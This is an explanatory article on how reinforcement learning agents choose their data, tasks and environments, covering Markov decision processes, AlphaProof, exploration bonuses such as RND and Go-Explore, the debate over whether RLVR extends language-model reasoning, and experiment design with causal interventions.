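# Can reinforcement learning agents choose their own data, environments and models?

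## What does a reinforcement learning agent decide, and what is decided for it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to reach a goal by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon, Go and StarCraft II as well as the best human players, to cut the cost of cooling data centres, and more recently to make large language models (the text-predicting networks behind chatbots) better at mathematics and programming.

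Most machine learning starts from data that people have already collected. A reinforcement learning program produces its data by acting, so in one sense it chooses its data. Some researchers expect such programs to soon choose much more, including their own experiments, practice problems and goals. How far that could go depends on which parts of the set-up the program controls.

### The interaction loop

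Reinforcement learning researchers divide the world into an *agent*, the part of the system that selects actions and learns from what follows, and an *environment*, which is everything else. The environment may be a computer program, a simulator or the physical world. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and selects an action. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent selects actions by a rule called its *policy*, and learning means changing that rule. The policy is usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action.

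The standard formal description is the *Markov decision process*, a tuple of five items (S, A, P, R, ρ):

- S is the set of states the environment can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition rule: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward function, which assigns a number to taking action a in state s.
- ρ is the starting distribution: the probability of each state at the beginning of an attempt.

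"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent may see only part of the state, so what it sees is called an "observation". For example, a camera does not show what is behind a closed door.

The goal of training is to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over an attempt (an *episode*), often with later rewards discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state onward under the agent's current policy. Values help because rewards often come late. An action that brings no immediate reward may still be good if it leads to a high-value state, and an agent with decent value estimates can learn this before the episode ends.

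Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy selects action a in state s. The probability of any particular record of states and actions is then a product:

ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The agent controls the π factors, and designers or nature supply ρ and P. In the standard set-up, designers also supply the reward function, which does not appear in the product but determines the direction in which training changes π.

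A small example shows how strongly the π factors can affect the data an agent collects. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a door at each end. The room on the left always gives a reward of 1. The room on the right gives 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 2. The robot does not know these rewards, and its first policy chooses the left door 99 times in 100. The chance that it goes through 100 episodes without receiving the reward of 10 is 0.998 to the power 100, about 82%. Its records then contain either nothing about the right-hand room or only zeros, so training on them gives it no reason to go right more often and may give it a reason to go right less often. If the policy had chosen each door half the time, the same chance would have been 0.9 to the power 100, less than 3 in 100,000. Only the policy differs between the two cases, but it changes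 the dataset, which in turn shapes the next policy, so an early mistake can hide the evidence that would correct it. Methods of *exploration*, which means acting to gain information instead of acting on the current best guess, exist largely to prevent this.

### Learning without acting

In supervised learning, a model's predictions do not affect the data it is trained on. People assemble pairs of inputs and correct answers, such as photographs and labels, and the model learns to predict the answers. The first training stage of a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word across a fixed body of text, works in much the same way.

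*Offline* reinforcement learning lies in between. The learner receives a log of states, actions, rewards and next states that some other policy produced (hospital records, for instance, or the journeys of a robot under an older controller) and has to work out a better policy without taking any actions itself. The mathematics of return and value stays the same, but the π factors in the product above now come from the policy that produced the log. If the log holds only trips through the left door, the learner cannot work out the reward in the right-hand room. It may extrapolate wrongly and give that room a value of 5, and nothing in the log will contradict it. An *online* agent, one that learns while it acts, would enter the room because of the same error, collect 2 on average and revise its estimate. Offline methods appeal to people who work with patients or expensive robots because an online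 agent has to act on its errors to correct them, and those actions can do harm.

### A real case: AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, fits the formal description closely. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its environment, which is built on Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The state consists of the hypotheses so far and the goals still open in Lean, which the agent observes as a string of text. An action is a *tactic*, a short written command, such as one that lets p stand for the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean either rejects the tactic or moves to a new state. An episode begins with a statement to prove and ends when Lean has verified a proof or the computing budget runs out. Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so the shortest proof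 gets the highest return.

Designers settle much in advance through the definition of return, including which kinds of proof the agent favours. When a tactic splits a goal into several independent subgoals, Hubert and colleagues count only the return of the longest branch, instead of the more obvious sum over all branches. Suppose one split leaves branches of five and three tactics, and another leaves two branches of four. Under a sum, both would score −8. Under the team's rule they score −5 and −4, so training pushes the agent towards the even split, which the team regarded as a merit of the rule.

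A single network with 3 billion parameters reads the Lean state and outputs a list of promising tactics (the policy) and an estimate of the return (the value). A tree search then tries the tactics in Lean, mostly exploring the branches that look best.

The team first trained the network to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. Reinforcement learning came third and took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). It needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a language model to translate problems from ordinary language, and turned about 1 million of them into some 80 million formal statements. Mistranslated statements were still useful, because the agent could try to prove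 or disprove them. A "matchmaker" program gave the agent each statement, limited how much computing it could use, and chose at random whether it should try to prove or disprove the statement.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems. Experts had translated them into Lean by hand, and each solution took two to three days of computation. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

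When search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can use test-time reinforcement learning. A generator writes variants of the problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and the agent trains on them. On a benchmark of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of test-time learning per problem.

### What there is to choose

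Actions are the lowest level at which an agent might choose. The next levels are the *experiment*, a series of actions used to answer a question about how the environment works, and the *task*, a goal within an environment whose rules are already given. The higher levels are the environment itself, then the agent's learning system, which may include a *world model* (a learned predictor of how the environment will respond to an action), and finally the reward.

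| Level | In the corridor | Who decides in AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, and so data | Which door to take | The agent, tactic by tactic |
| Experiments | Trying the right door twenty times to find out how often it pays | Nobody: the search looks for proofs and does not test hypotheses about Lean |
| Tasks | Reaching the right-hand room within ten steps | The team, by way of the translator and the matchmaker; for hard problems, the variant generator |
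| Environments | A longer corridor, or one with a third door | The team: Lean, Mathlib and about 100 elementary theorems of their own |
| World model and learning algorithm | A predictor of what each room pays; the rule that turns records into a new policy | The team: Lean itself executes the tactics, and the training algorithm is fixed |
| Reward | What each room pays | The team: −1 per tactic |

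The word "choose" also has three meanings, and switching between them can easily make a system sound more independent than it is.

An agent may **pick from a designer's list**. Someone draws ten corridors, and the robot selects the one in which it will practise next.

An agent may **generate new items using a format and a criterion that the designer fixed**. For example, a robot draws its own corridors on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and a formula from the designers scores each drawing by how much the robot learns there. The designers set the grid and the formula but did not foresee the particular corridors.

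Or it may **revise the criterion itself**: the robot replaces the formula.

AlphaProof already generates its own actions rather than choosing them from a list, since a tactic is free text and there are too many possible tactics to list. Each tactic must follow Lean's grammar, and proof length is the criterion for judging them. The variant generator does something similar for tasks. No part of the system revises the criteria used to judge what it generates.

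Revision is also the hardest of the three to define. A new formula is better or worse than the old one only by some further standard. If the designers wrote that standard, the robot is still generating within limits that people set, only at a higher level. The highest standard need not come from people, since natural selection plausibly supplied it for animals. For a program in training, it comes by default from whoever wrote the training code, so a claim that an agent sets its own criterion should explain by what standard the new criterion was judged an improvement.

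### The claim that experience will take over

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue for self-generated data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that AI developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human-made data good enough to improve a strong model, and that human data cannot contain theorems and technologies people have not yet discovered. They conclude that progress needs a source of data that improves with the learner, because "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". An agent's interaction with its environment is such a source, since a stronger agent gets into situations that a weaker one never reaches. Silver and Sutton expect this kind of experience to eventually dwarf human data.

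"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its leading example. According to the paper, AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more.

That ratio of a thousand to one may well be right as a count of formal proofs. The figures from Hubert and colleagues neither confirm nor contradict it, since their 300,000 counts single proof steps and their 80 million counts statements to be proved. But the ratio understates what people contributed, because it omits the 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, presumably written mostly by people, and the million problems behind the translated ones. Silver and Sutton would probably not object much to this correction, since they allow that a small amount of human data may make a large amount of autonomous learning possible.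 They also remark that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience.

The claim about static procedures depends on what "static" means. When a program learns Go by playing against itself, the code that produces the games never changes, yet the games get harder because the opponent improves. So the claim has to be about procedures whose output does not respond to the learner. Read that way, it is close to a truism, at least where there is a limit to how difficult the output can get. The word "quickly" remains open to question, because the essay gives no rate. It also gives no measurement to support its assertion that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing".

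AlphaProof provides some mixed evidence here. A language model generated its 80 million training statements. As training went on, the agent proved or disproved a steadily rising share of them until only a fraction remained undecided, roughly as one would expect of a learner outgrowing a fixed supply. With fresh variants at test time, its performance on Olympiad problems then rose by almost 15 percentage points. But this took 500 TPU-days, a thousand times as much computation as the 12 TPU-hours it is compared with, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of new material from that of extra computation. Hubert and colleagues do find that the quality and number of the variants influence the result, which is some evidence that the new material matters.

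An agent can also generate a lot of data while choosing very little. A robot that walks a corridor a billion times will produce far more data about it than any human record contains, but the robot will have chosen only which door to take. Silver and Sutton promise agents that decide more than this. Their agents would design and run experiments in materials science or medicine, keep correcting a world model as they go, and work for *grounded rewards*, which are measured from consequences in the environment and not from a person's advance judgement of an action. AlphaProof supports very little of that, since people fixed nearly every level of decision above the choice of tactic. Silver and Sutton also concede that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded in closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward and did not extend to open-ended reality. They argue that agents which can use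 computers and tools, along with newer training methods, now make this possible.

### Who is building on it

Both men have since started companies. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London and aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. By September it had taken on six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power for what it calls "superlearners", as Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. Kahn describes reinforcement learning in the usual way, as learning to maximise a reward "that the person training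 the model establishes".

Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes the lab's long-term goal, an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Sutton had described the design the lab is named after in a talk, *The Oak Architecture*. In this design, every component keeps learning for as long as the agent runs. Each weight in the network has its own step size (how far one new piece of evidence moves it), and the agent learns those step sizes too. It also constructs features from its experience and sets itself subtasks based on them, so it would choose some of its own tasks.

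Sutton and Javed now go further on synthetic data than the 2025 essay did. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call it "a big mistake", arguing that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. This appears to conflict with AlphaProof's training, which used 80 million synthetic statements. The two are compatible if mathematics is a special case, because Lean checks a proof with certainty wherever the statement came from, and few other environments have such a checker.

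## How does an agent decide which experience to collect?

The robot in the corridor learned nothing about the right-hand room because it kept taking the door it already rated best. Exploration methods give an agent another basis for choosing actions. The simplest methods rely on random choice, and more elaborate ones measure what the agent has yet to learn.

### From chance to counting

With *ε-greedy* exploration, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated return, but with a small probability ε (say 0.1) it takes a random action. This method takes little computation and works well where rewards are common, but badly where a reward comes only after a long run of correct actions.

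Suppose an agent faces a chain of 20 positions with two buttons at each. One button moves the agent to the next position and the other ends the episode, and the correct button differs from position to position. The only reward is 1, given after the twentieth correct press. An agent that presses at random reaches it with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average, and each extra position doubles that number of episodes. An ε-greedy agent has nothing to learn from until it first reaches the reward, so it does no better and may do far worse. Its untrained network may happen to assign the wrong button a higher value at every position. With ε = 0.1, it would then press the correct button only 5% of the time and reach the reward with probability 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶.

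Random presses take no account of what the agent has already tried. Count-based methods do. The agent records N(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and adds a bonus that shrinks as this count grows. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, give the rule from an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008:

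V(s) = max over a of [ R̂(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] + β / √N(s, a) ]

Here R̂ is the average reward so far, E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state according to the transitions the agent has recorded, and β is a constant the designer sets. An action with a count of zero gets a larger bonus than any other. Because the bonus is part of the value, it also raises the value of earlier positions from which the agent can reach an untried button, so the agent plans a route to the button.

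Suppose the agent presses correctly at positions 1 and 2 and wrongly at position 3, which ends the episode. In the next episode it has a reason to return to position 3, where the other button is still untried, and it already knows the way. Until the agent finds the reward, it can always get to an untried button, so each failed episode rules out one wrong button. There are 20 wrong buttons, so the agent reaches the reward by its 21st episode at the latest, after at most 230 presses. For a chain of n positions, the limits are n + 1 episodes and roughly n²/2 presses. Both limits are polynomial in n, whereas the random agent's requirements grow as 2ⁿ.

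When outcomes are random, an agent needs to try each action more than once, and the square root in the bonus affects how many times it does. The bonus shrinks as 1/√N because the uncertainty of an average does. Suppose that in the corridor the left door always gives a reward of 1, the right door gives 10 one time in five, β = 3, and each door counts as a single action. While the right-hand room gives nothing, its score is 3/√N, so the agent keeps returning until that score falls to 1, after nine visits. The chance of nine empty visits in a row is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With a bonus of 3/N, the agent would give up after three visits, and the chance that all three are empty is 51%. More generally, Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, as Bellemare and colleagues recount. A larger β would lower the 13%, but the agent would also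 make more visits to rooms that are poor.

*Posterior sampling* gets a similar effect without a bonus. The agent starts with a prior probability for each environment M it might be in, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, p(M | data) ∝ p(data | M) · p(M). Before each episode, it draws one M at random using the current probabilities, works out the best policy for that M, and follows it until the episode ends. In the chain, each M is a complete guess at the 20 correct buttons. The agent guesses wrong at ten positions on average, and each wrong guess uses up one episode and is never repeated, so the agent needs 11 episodes on average. Some of this efficiency comes from the prior, because someone has already built into it the fact that every position has exactly one correct button.

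### When no state comes up twice

Counting breaks down in a video game, because the same screen almost never appears twice and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. Their agent trains a density model, which assigns a probability to each screen on the basis of all the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same screen straight afterwards. A familiar screen barely changes the model, while a new one makes its own probability jump. If one sighting has to raise the count by exactly one, the pseudo-count must be

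N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a model that only records frequencies, a screen seen once in 100 frames has ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, and the formula returns the correct count, 1. A model that generalises also gives a count above zero to a new screen that looks like old ones.

Other methods reward the agent for prediction error. This *curiosity* bonus is an *intrinsic reward*, one computed from the agent's own learning or uncertainty. The agent trains a network to predict the result of its action and receives the error as a bonus, ‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s, a)‖², where φ(s′) is a list of numbers summarising the next state and φ̂(s, a) is the prediction of that list. States the agent knows well produce small errors, so the bonus drives it towards unfamiliar ones.

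*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses an arbitrary prediction problem to measure how familiar an observation is. A network f has random weights that stay fixed, and a second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the output of f on whatever the agent observes. The bonus is the squared error, ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖². This error is small on images like those f̂ has trained on and large on others. The method, called RND, needs only one extra pass through a network. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), it has two drawbacks: the random network needs suitable starting weights, and the bonus fades as f̂ becomes good at copying f everywhere.

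### The noisy television

If a maze contains a television showing random static, an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning its bonus by watching the screen, because no network can predict the next frame. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this thought experiment by giving an agent a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some long runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

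This happens because prediction error combines two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data and falls as data comes in. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, so more data doesn't remove it. Any source of chance can therefore act like the television. Burda and colleagues found an example in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which they ran with *sticky actions*, meaning that the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would cross the boundary. It scored 400 on average, compared with 8,152 for the RND agent.

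RND avoids this trap because f is a fixed function, so the correct answer for a given input is never random. But the input can still be random, and every frame of static is a new image. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent in a maze carried a television that it could watch at any time, and its RND bonus was highest while it watched.

*Learning progress* rewards the agent for the fall in error, eₙ − eₙ₊₁, instead of the error itself, where eₙ is the error before an update and eₙ₊₁ is the error after it. If static gives an error of 10 both before and after, the bonus is zero. A new room where the error falls from 10 to 6 gives a bonus of 4, and a room the agent has mastered gives no bonus. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work. For a long time, learning progress took too much computation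 to use at scale.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) describe a version that needs less computation. Instead of storing the old predictor and running it again, they train a second network, g, to estimate the size of the predictor's error before its last update. The bonus is g(o, a) − ε, where o is the current observation, a is the action and ε is the log of the predictor's present mean squared error. They tested it in a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit. With a wall of flickering noise in the middle room, their agent visited 1,434 places, more than any other method tested. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations visited slightly more places than theirs.

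The results on a second test, a car on a hill, are less clear. With noise, the learning-progress agent covered 67% of the possible states and the runner-up 61%, but the agent's result came from only five runs and had a standard deviation of almost 15 percentage points. Without noise it covered 76.5%, and four of its six rivals covered more, three of them around 90%. Rewarding learning progress therefore seems to protect against noise but reduce coverage when there is none. It may also lead an agent to give up too early. Bellemare and colleagues show that information gain, a common measure of learning progress, shrinks at least as fast as 1/N̂, the rate at which the corridor agent did so. The agent will also earn a bonus for learning patterns that are useless.

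### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years *Montezuma's Revenge* was the standard test of exploration. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and its rewards lie hundreds of precise actions apart. The average human score is 4,753. In Burda and colleagues' tests, a standard algorithm with no exploration bonus averaged 2,497. The pseudo-count agent of 2016 learned to pass through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600. RND scored 8,152 and was the first method to beat the human average without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

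RND still rarely finished the first level, for a reason that is relevant to bonuses in general. The level has six doors and four keys, each of which can open any one door. The last room lies behind two doors, so to reach it the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the reward for opening them. The novelty bonus was too small to make up for that loss, so the agent found this plan only occasionally, by chance.

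Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blamed two other weaknesses. An agent may lose track of a promising area after its bonus there has faded, and the random actions it takes in order to explore may knock it off course on the way back. Their method, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. Pick a stored state from an archive, with a preference for promising ones.
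2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the simulator's state.
3. Take random actions for up to 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Shrink each new screen to a coarse greyscale image, and treat screens with the same image as one *cell*. Store every new cell, and replace the route to an old one if the new route is better.

In the 20-button chain, an agent that presses buttons at random but always restarts from the furthest position it has reached needs about 21 attempts on average, because it never has to reach that position by chance again. A second phase trains a policy on the best routes with sticky actions switched on, so that the policy can handle randomness.

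Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same conditions. Defining cells by room, position, level and keys instead of by shrunken screens raised the average to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. A good part of this comes from the ability to reload a simulator, which a robot in a real building can't do. A variant that had to return to stored states using a learned policy averaged 97,728 with the same detailed cells, far lower but still well above any earlier method.

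*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, let the agent adjust how much it explored. It trained 32 policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the novelty bonus and its own discount γ, so that some mostly sought novelty and others mostly sought points. Before each episode, a small controller chose which policy to run, using the game scores each had recently earned plus a bonus for those it had rarely tried. In some games, the controller began with exploratory policies and later switched to ones that pursued points over longer horizons.

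Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It scored 9,352 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and needed 78 billion frames to pass the benchmark on its slowest game, *Skiing*. Ecoffet and colleagues objected that the Agent57 team had made the task easier by testing without sticky actions, in mostly deterministic games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) later introduced an agent that needed less experience. It scored about 862,000 on *Asterix* after 200 million frames, compared with about 763,000 for Agent57 after 90 billion, though Agent57 still scored far higher on *Alien*.

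### Language models: does training find anything new?

Language models explore in a much simpler way. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a problem, and a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, rewards the correct ones. Training then makes those answers more likely. The actions are tokens, and in the basic method the model explores by sampling from its own probabilities, with no count or bonus. This works because earlier training on text has made sensible tokens likely. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.9 gets all 20 right about 12% of the time.

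This kind of sampling tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers. Training frequently rewards correct solutions that the model writes often. A correct solution that appears once in a thousand attempts will probably be missing from the sample, so it gets no reward and loses probability to the common ones. This is the same problem as in the corridor example, with a rare line of reasoning in place of the right-hand door.

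Researchers measure the effect with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve each of two problems on 2% of attempts. After training, it might solve one of them on 90% of attempts and never solve the other. Average pass@1 would rise from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 would fall from 99% to 50%.

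Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a crossover like this on several mathematical benchmarks. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was in the tens or hundreds. They concluded that training makes a model better at selecting solutions it could already produce, but does not extend what it can solve. *AGPO* (2026) takes the same view and contrasts RLVR with older reinforcement learning, which kept generating new correct paths. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey on the same side of the dispute, reports that learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, does improve a model's pass@k at large k.

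One objection to this measure is that a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and 256 attempts give it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. On that measure, the trained models did better at every k. The objection is strongest for problems with short numerical answers, which are easy to get right by luck.

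A second reply comes from tracking individual problems through training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and retested them at each stage. A fair number became solvable, including some from a benchmark outside the training material, but other problems became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gain. Some of the new successes may be luck. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 1,000, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a second batch of attempts could then succeed without any training. The paper's other experiment is harder to attribute to luck. It restricted training updates to the hardest group of problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above that of the base model on difficult benchmarks.

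*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. This suggests that training builds something new in the network, but the new features could still be helping it produce the same solutions it could before, only more reliably.

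The two sides partly disagree about what "new" means. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so in principle the base model can already write any solution, given enough attempts. A program that plays random moves in Go could likewise play any winning game, but we would still say that it learned something from training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) shows how improving old skills can make new solutions reachable, because the chance of completing a solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight, so a problem that was mostly out of reach becomes practical to solve without the model learning any new kind of step.

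So the claim that training only reshuffles what the model could already do seems too strong, unless "could" means with unlimited attempts. The loss of rare solutions is much better established, since work on both sides reports it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes treating three jobs separately in training: preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones reliable, and discovering new ones. Ordinary RLVR does the second. The paper's method improves on it mostly by preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solved only occasionally. These are also the problems where repeated attempts are worth the compute.

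### Searching beyond one environment

Every method so far chooses among the experiences that one game, maze or set of problems can supply. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that this is too narrow, because a fixed simulator limits an agent just as a fixed dataset limits a supervised learner. Exploring the simulator changes which experiences the agent has and how often, but cannot add any that the simulator is unable to produce. They propose *generalised exploration*, a search through the whole space of possible training data. An outer loop finds or invents new data, including new environments, and an inner loop trains on it, perhaps with one of the exploration methods above.

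They support this with an example about a shopping assistant that learns from its own browsing. The assistant finds good prices on Amazon, so it goes there more often, collects more Amazon pages, gets better at using them, and finally visits no other shop. Formally, it has reached parameters θ* that satisfy

θ* = argmin over θ of E[L(Z, θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

where L is the model's error and D(θ*) is the data that the model's own behaviour brings in. The model is already the best possible one for the data it collects, so retraining changes nothing, however badly it would do elsewhere. The way out, for Jiang and colleagues, is to seek data on which the learner still fails and can improve quickly, and whose solutions are consistent with those it has learned elsewhere.

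They also note that one could give every possible environment a number and include that number in the state. All environments then become one enormous environment, and choosing among them becomes ordinary exploration. This is elegant, but the old difficulties return on a larger scale. The space of all environments contains endless unlearnable ones, which pose the same problem as a noisy television, so the search has to exclude them by requiring that the learner can improve. A search also needs a format for describing candidates, such as game levels or computer programs, and it can find only environments that the format can express.

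### What the designer fixed

| Method | Rule for seeking experience | State representation | Action set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | The value of ε | The input to the value network | Buttons or joystick moves |
| Count bonus | β/√N | A list of states, or a density model of screens | The same |
| Posterior sampling | The prior and Bayes' rule | The states in each candidate environment | The actions in each candidate environment |
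| RND | Squared error against a frozen network | Rescaled screens and random features | Joystick moves |
| Learning progress | Fall in log error | The observations that the network predicts | Moves in the maze or game |
| Go-Explore | Weights for picking stored cells | Shrunken screens, or room, position, level and keys | Joystick moves or robot joints |
| Agent57 | 32 pairs of β and γ, and the controller's rule | Features of the screen and a memory of the episode | Joystick moves |
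| RLVR | Sampling from the model, with a verifier's reward | The text so far | The model's vocabulary |

Two of these systems adjust part of their own exploration. Agent57 chooses from 32 policies listed by its designers. Go-Explore groups shrunken screen images into cells and repeatedly adjusts how coarsely it shrinks them, using its designers' formula, which favours an even spread of screens across cells. Neither system can add an action or rewrite the formula.

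The state representation can matter more than the choice of bonus. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore scored about 40 times as much with cells built from rooms, positions, levels and keys as with cells built from shrunken screen images. Some of that gain came from extra rules for picking cells, which the game-specific cells made possible. People designed both the cells and the rules, and they knew before training began that keys and rooms mattered in the game.

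## Can an agent run experiments to find out how things work?

Exploration gives an agent varied experience, some of which may happen to reveal how the environment works. In an experiment, the agent has several hypotheses and chooses an action for which they predict different results, so the result counts against some of them.

Suppose a room has a lamp and eight switches, exactly one of which controls the lamp. In each test, an agent sets every switch to on or off and looks at the lamp, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible settings. An agent with a bonus for untried actions has a reason to try all 256. An agent that is trying to identify the switch can do it in three tests, and it would learn nothing more from the other 253 settings.

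### What a test is worth

*Expected information gain* measures how much a test can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. The uncertainty itself is measured by *entropy*:

H = −Σ p(h) · log₂ p(h)

where p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h. With eight equally likely switches, the entropy is 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single one out. The expected information gain of a test a is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it:

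EIG(a) = H(before) − Σ over outcomes o of p(o | a) · H(after o)

If the agent turns on one switch, the lamp lights with probability 1/8, which identifies the right switch. With probability 7/8 it stays dark and seven candidates remain, or log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The average entropy after the test is 7/8 × 2.81 ≈ 2.46 bits, down from 3 bits, so the test provides about 0.54 bits of information. If the agent turns on four switches together, four candidates (2 bits) remain whether or not the lamp lights, so the test provides 1 bit. Halving the candidates each time finds the switch in three tests, compared with an average of 4.4 when trying switches one at a time.

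This measure also deals with the noisy television. Suppose a ninth switch turns on a screen of random static. All the hypotheses about the lamp give any particular frame the same probability, so seeing the frame doesn't make any hypothesis more or less likely, and the gain is zero.

However, the calculation gives the right answer only if the correct hypothesis is on the list. Suppose the lamp needs switches 1 and 5 to be on together. The agent turns on switches 1 to 4 and the lamp stays dark, so it rules them out. It then tries 5 and 6 together, then 7 alone, and the lamp stays dark each time. After three well-chosen tests, the agent is wrongly certain that switch 8 works the lamp.

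### Watching and intervening

In causal inference, an *observation* records variables as they occur. (Reinforcement learning uses the same word for anything the agent receives as input.) An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with exercise, heart health and age. Age is a *confounder* because it affects both exercise and heart health, so it can make them correlate even if neither affects the other.

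An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Half of a population is young and half is old, and 80% of the young exercise, compared with 20% of the old. Exercise has no effect on the heart, but 90% of the young have healthy hearts, compared with 50% of the old. As a result, 82% of people who exercise have healthy hearts, compared with 58% of those who don't. If researchers decide by coin toss who exercises, 70% of each group will have healthy hearts and the difference disappears.

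The two calculations differ in a single term. With E for exercise, H for health and A for age:

- observing: p(H | E = e) = Σ over A of p(H | e, A) · p(A | e)
- intervening: p(H | do(E = e)) = Σ over A of p(H | e, A) · p(A)

The first formula uses the ages of the people who chose e, and the second uses everyone's ages. Anyone who has recorded age can work out the second answer from observations alone. If nobody has recorded the confounder, finding that answer often requires an intervention.

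A reinforcement learning agent intervenes whenever it acts. Its choice of action depends only on what it has observed and perhaps on chance, so once the learner accounts for those observations, no hidden cause can link the action to the result.

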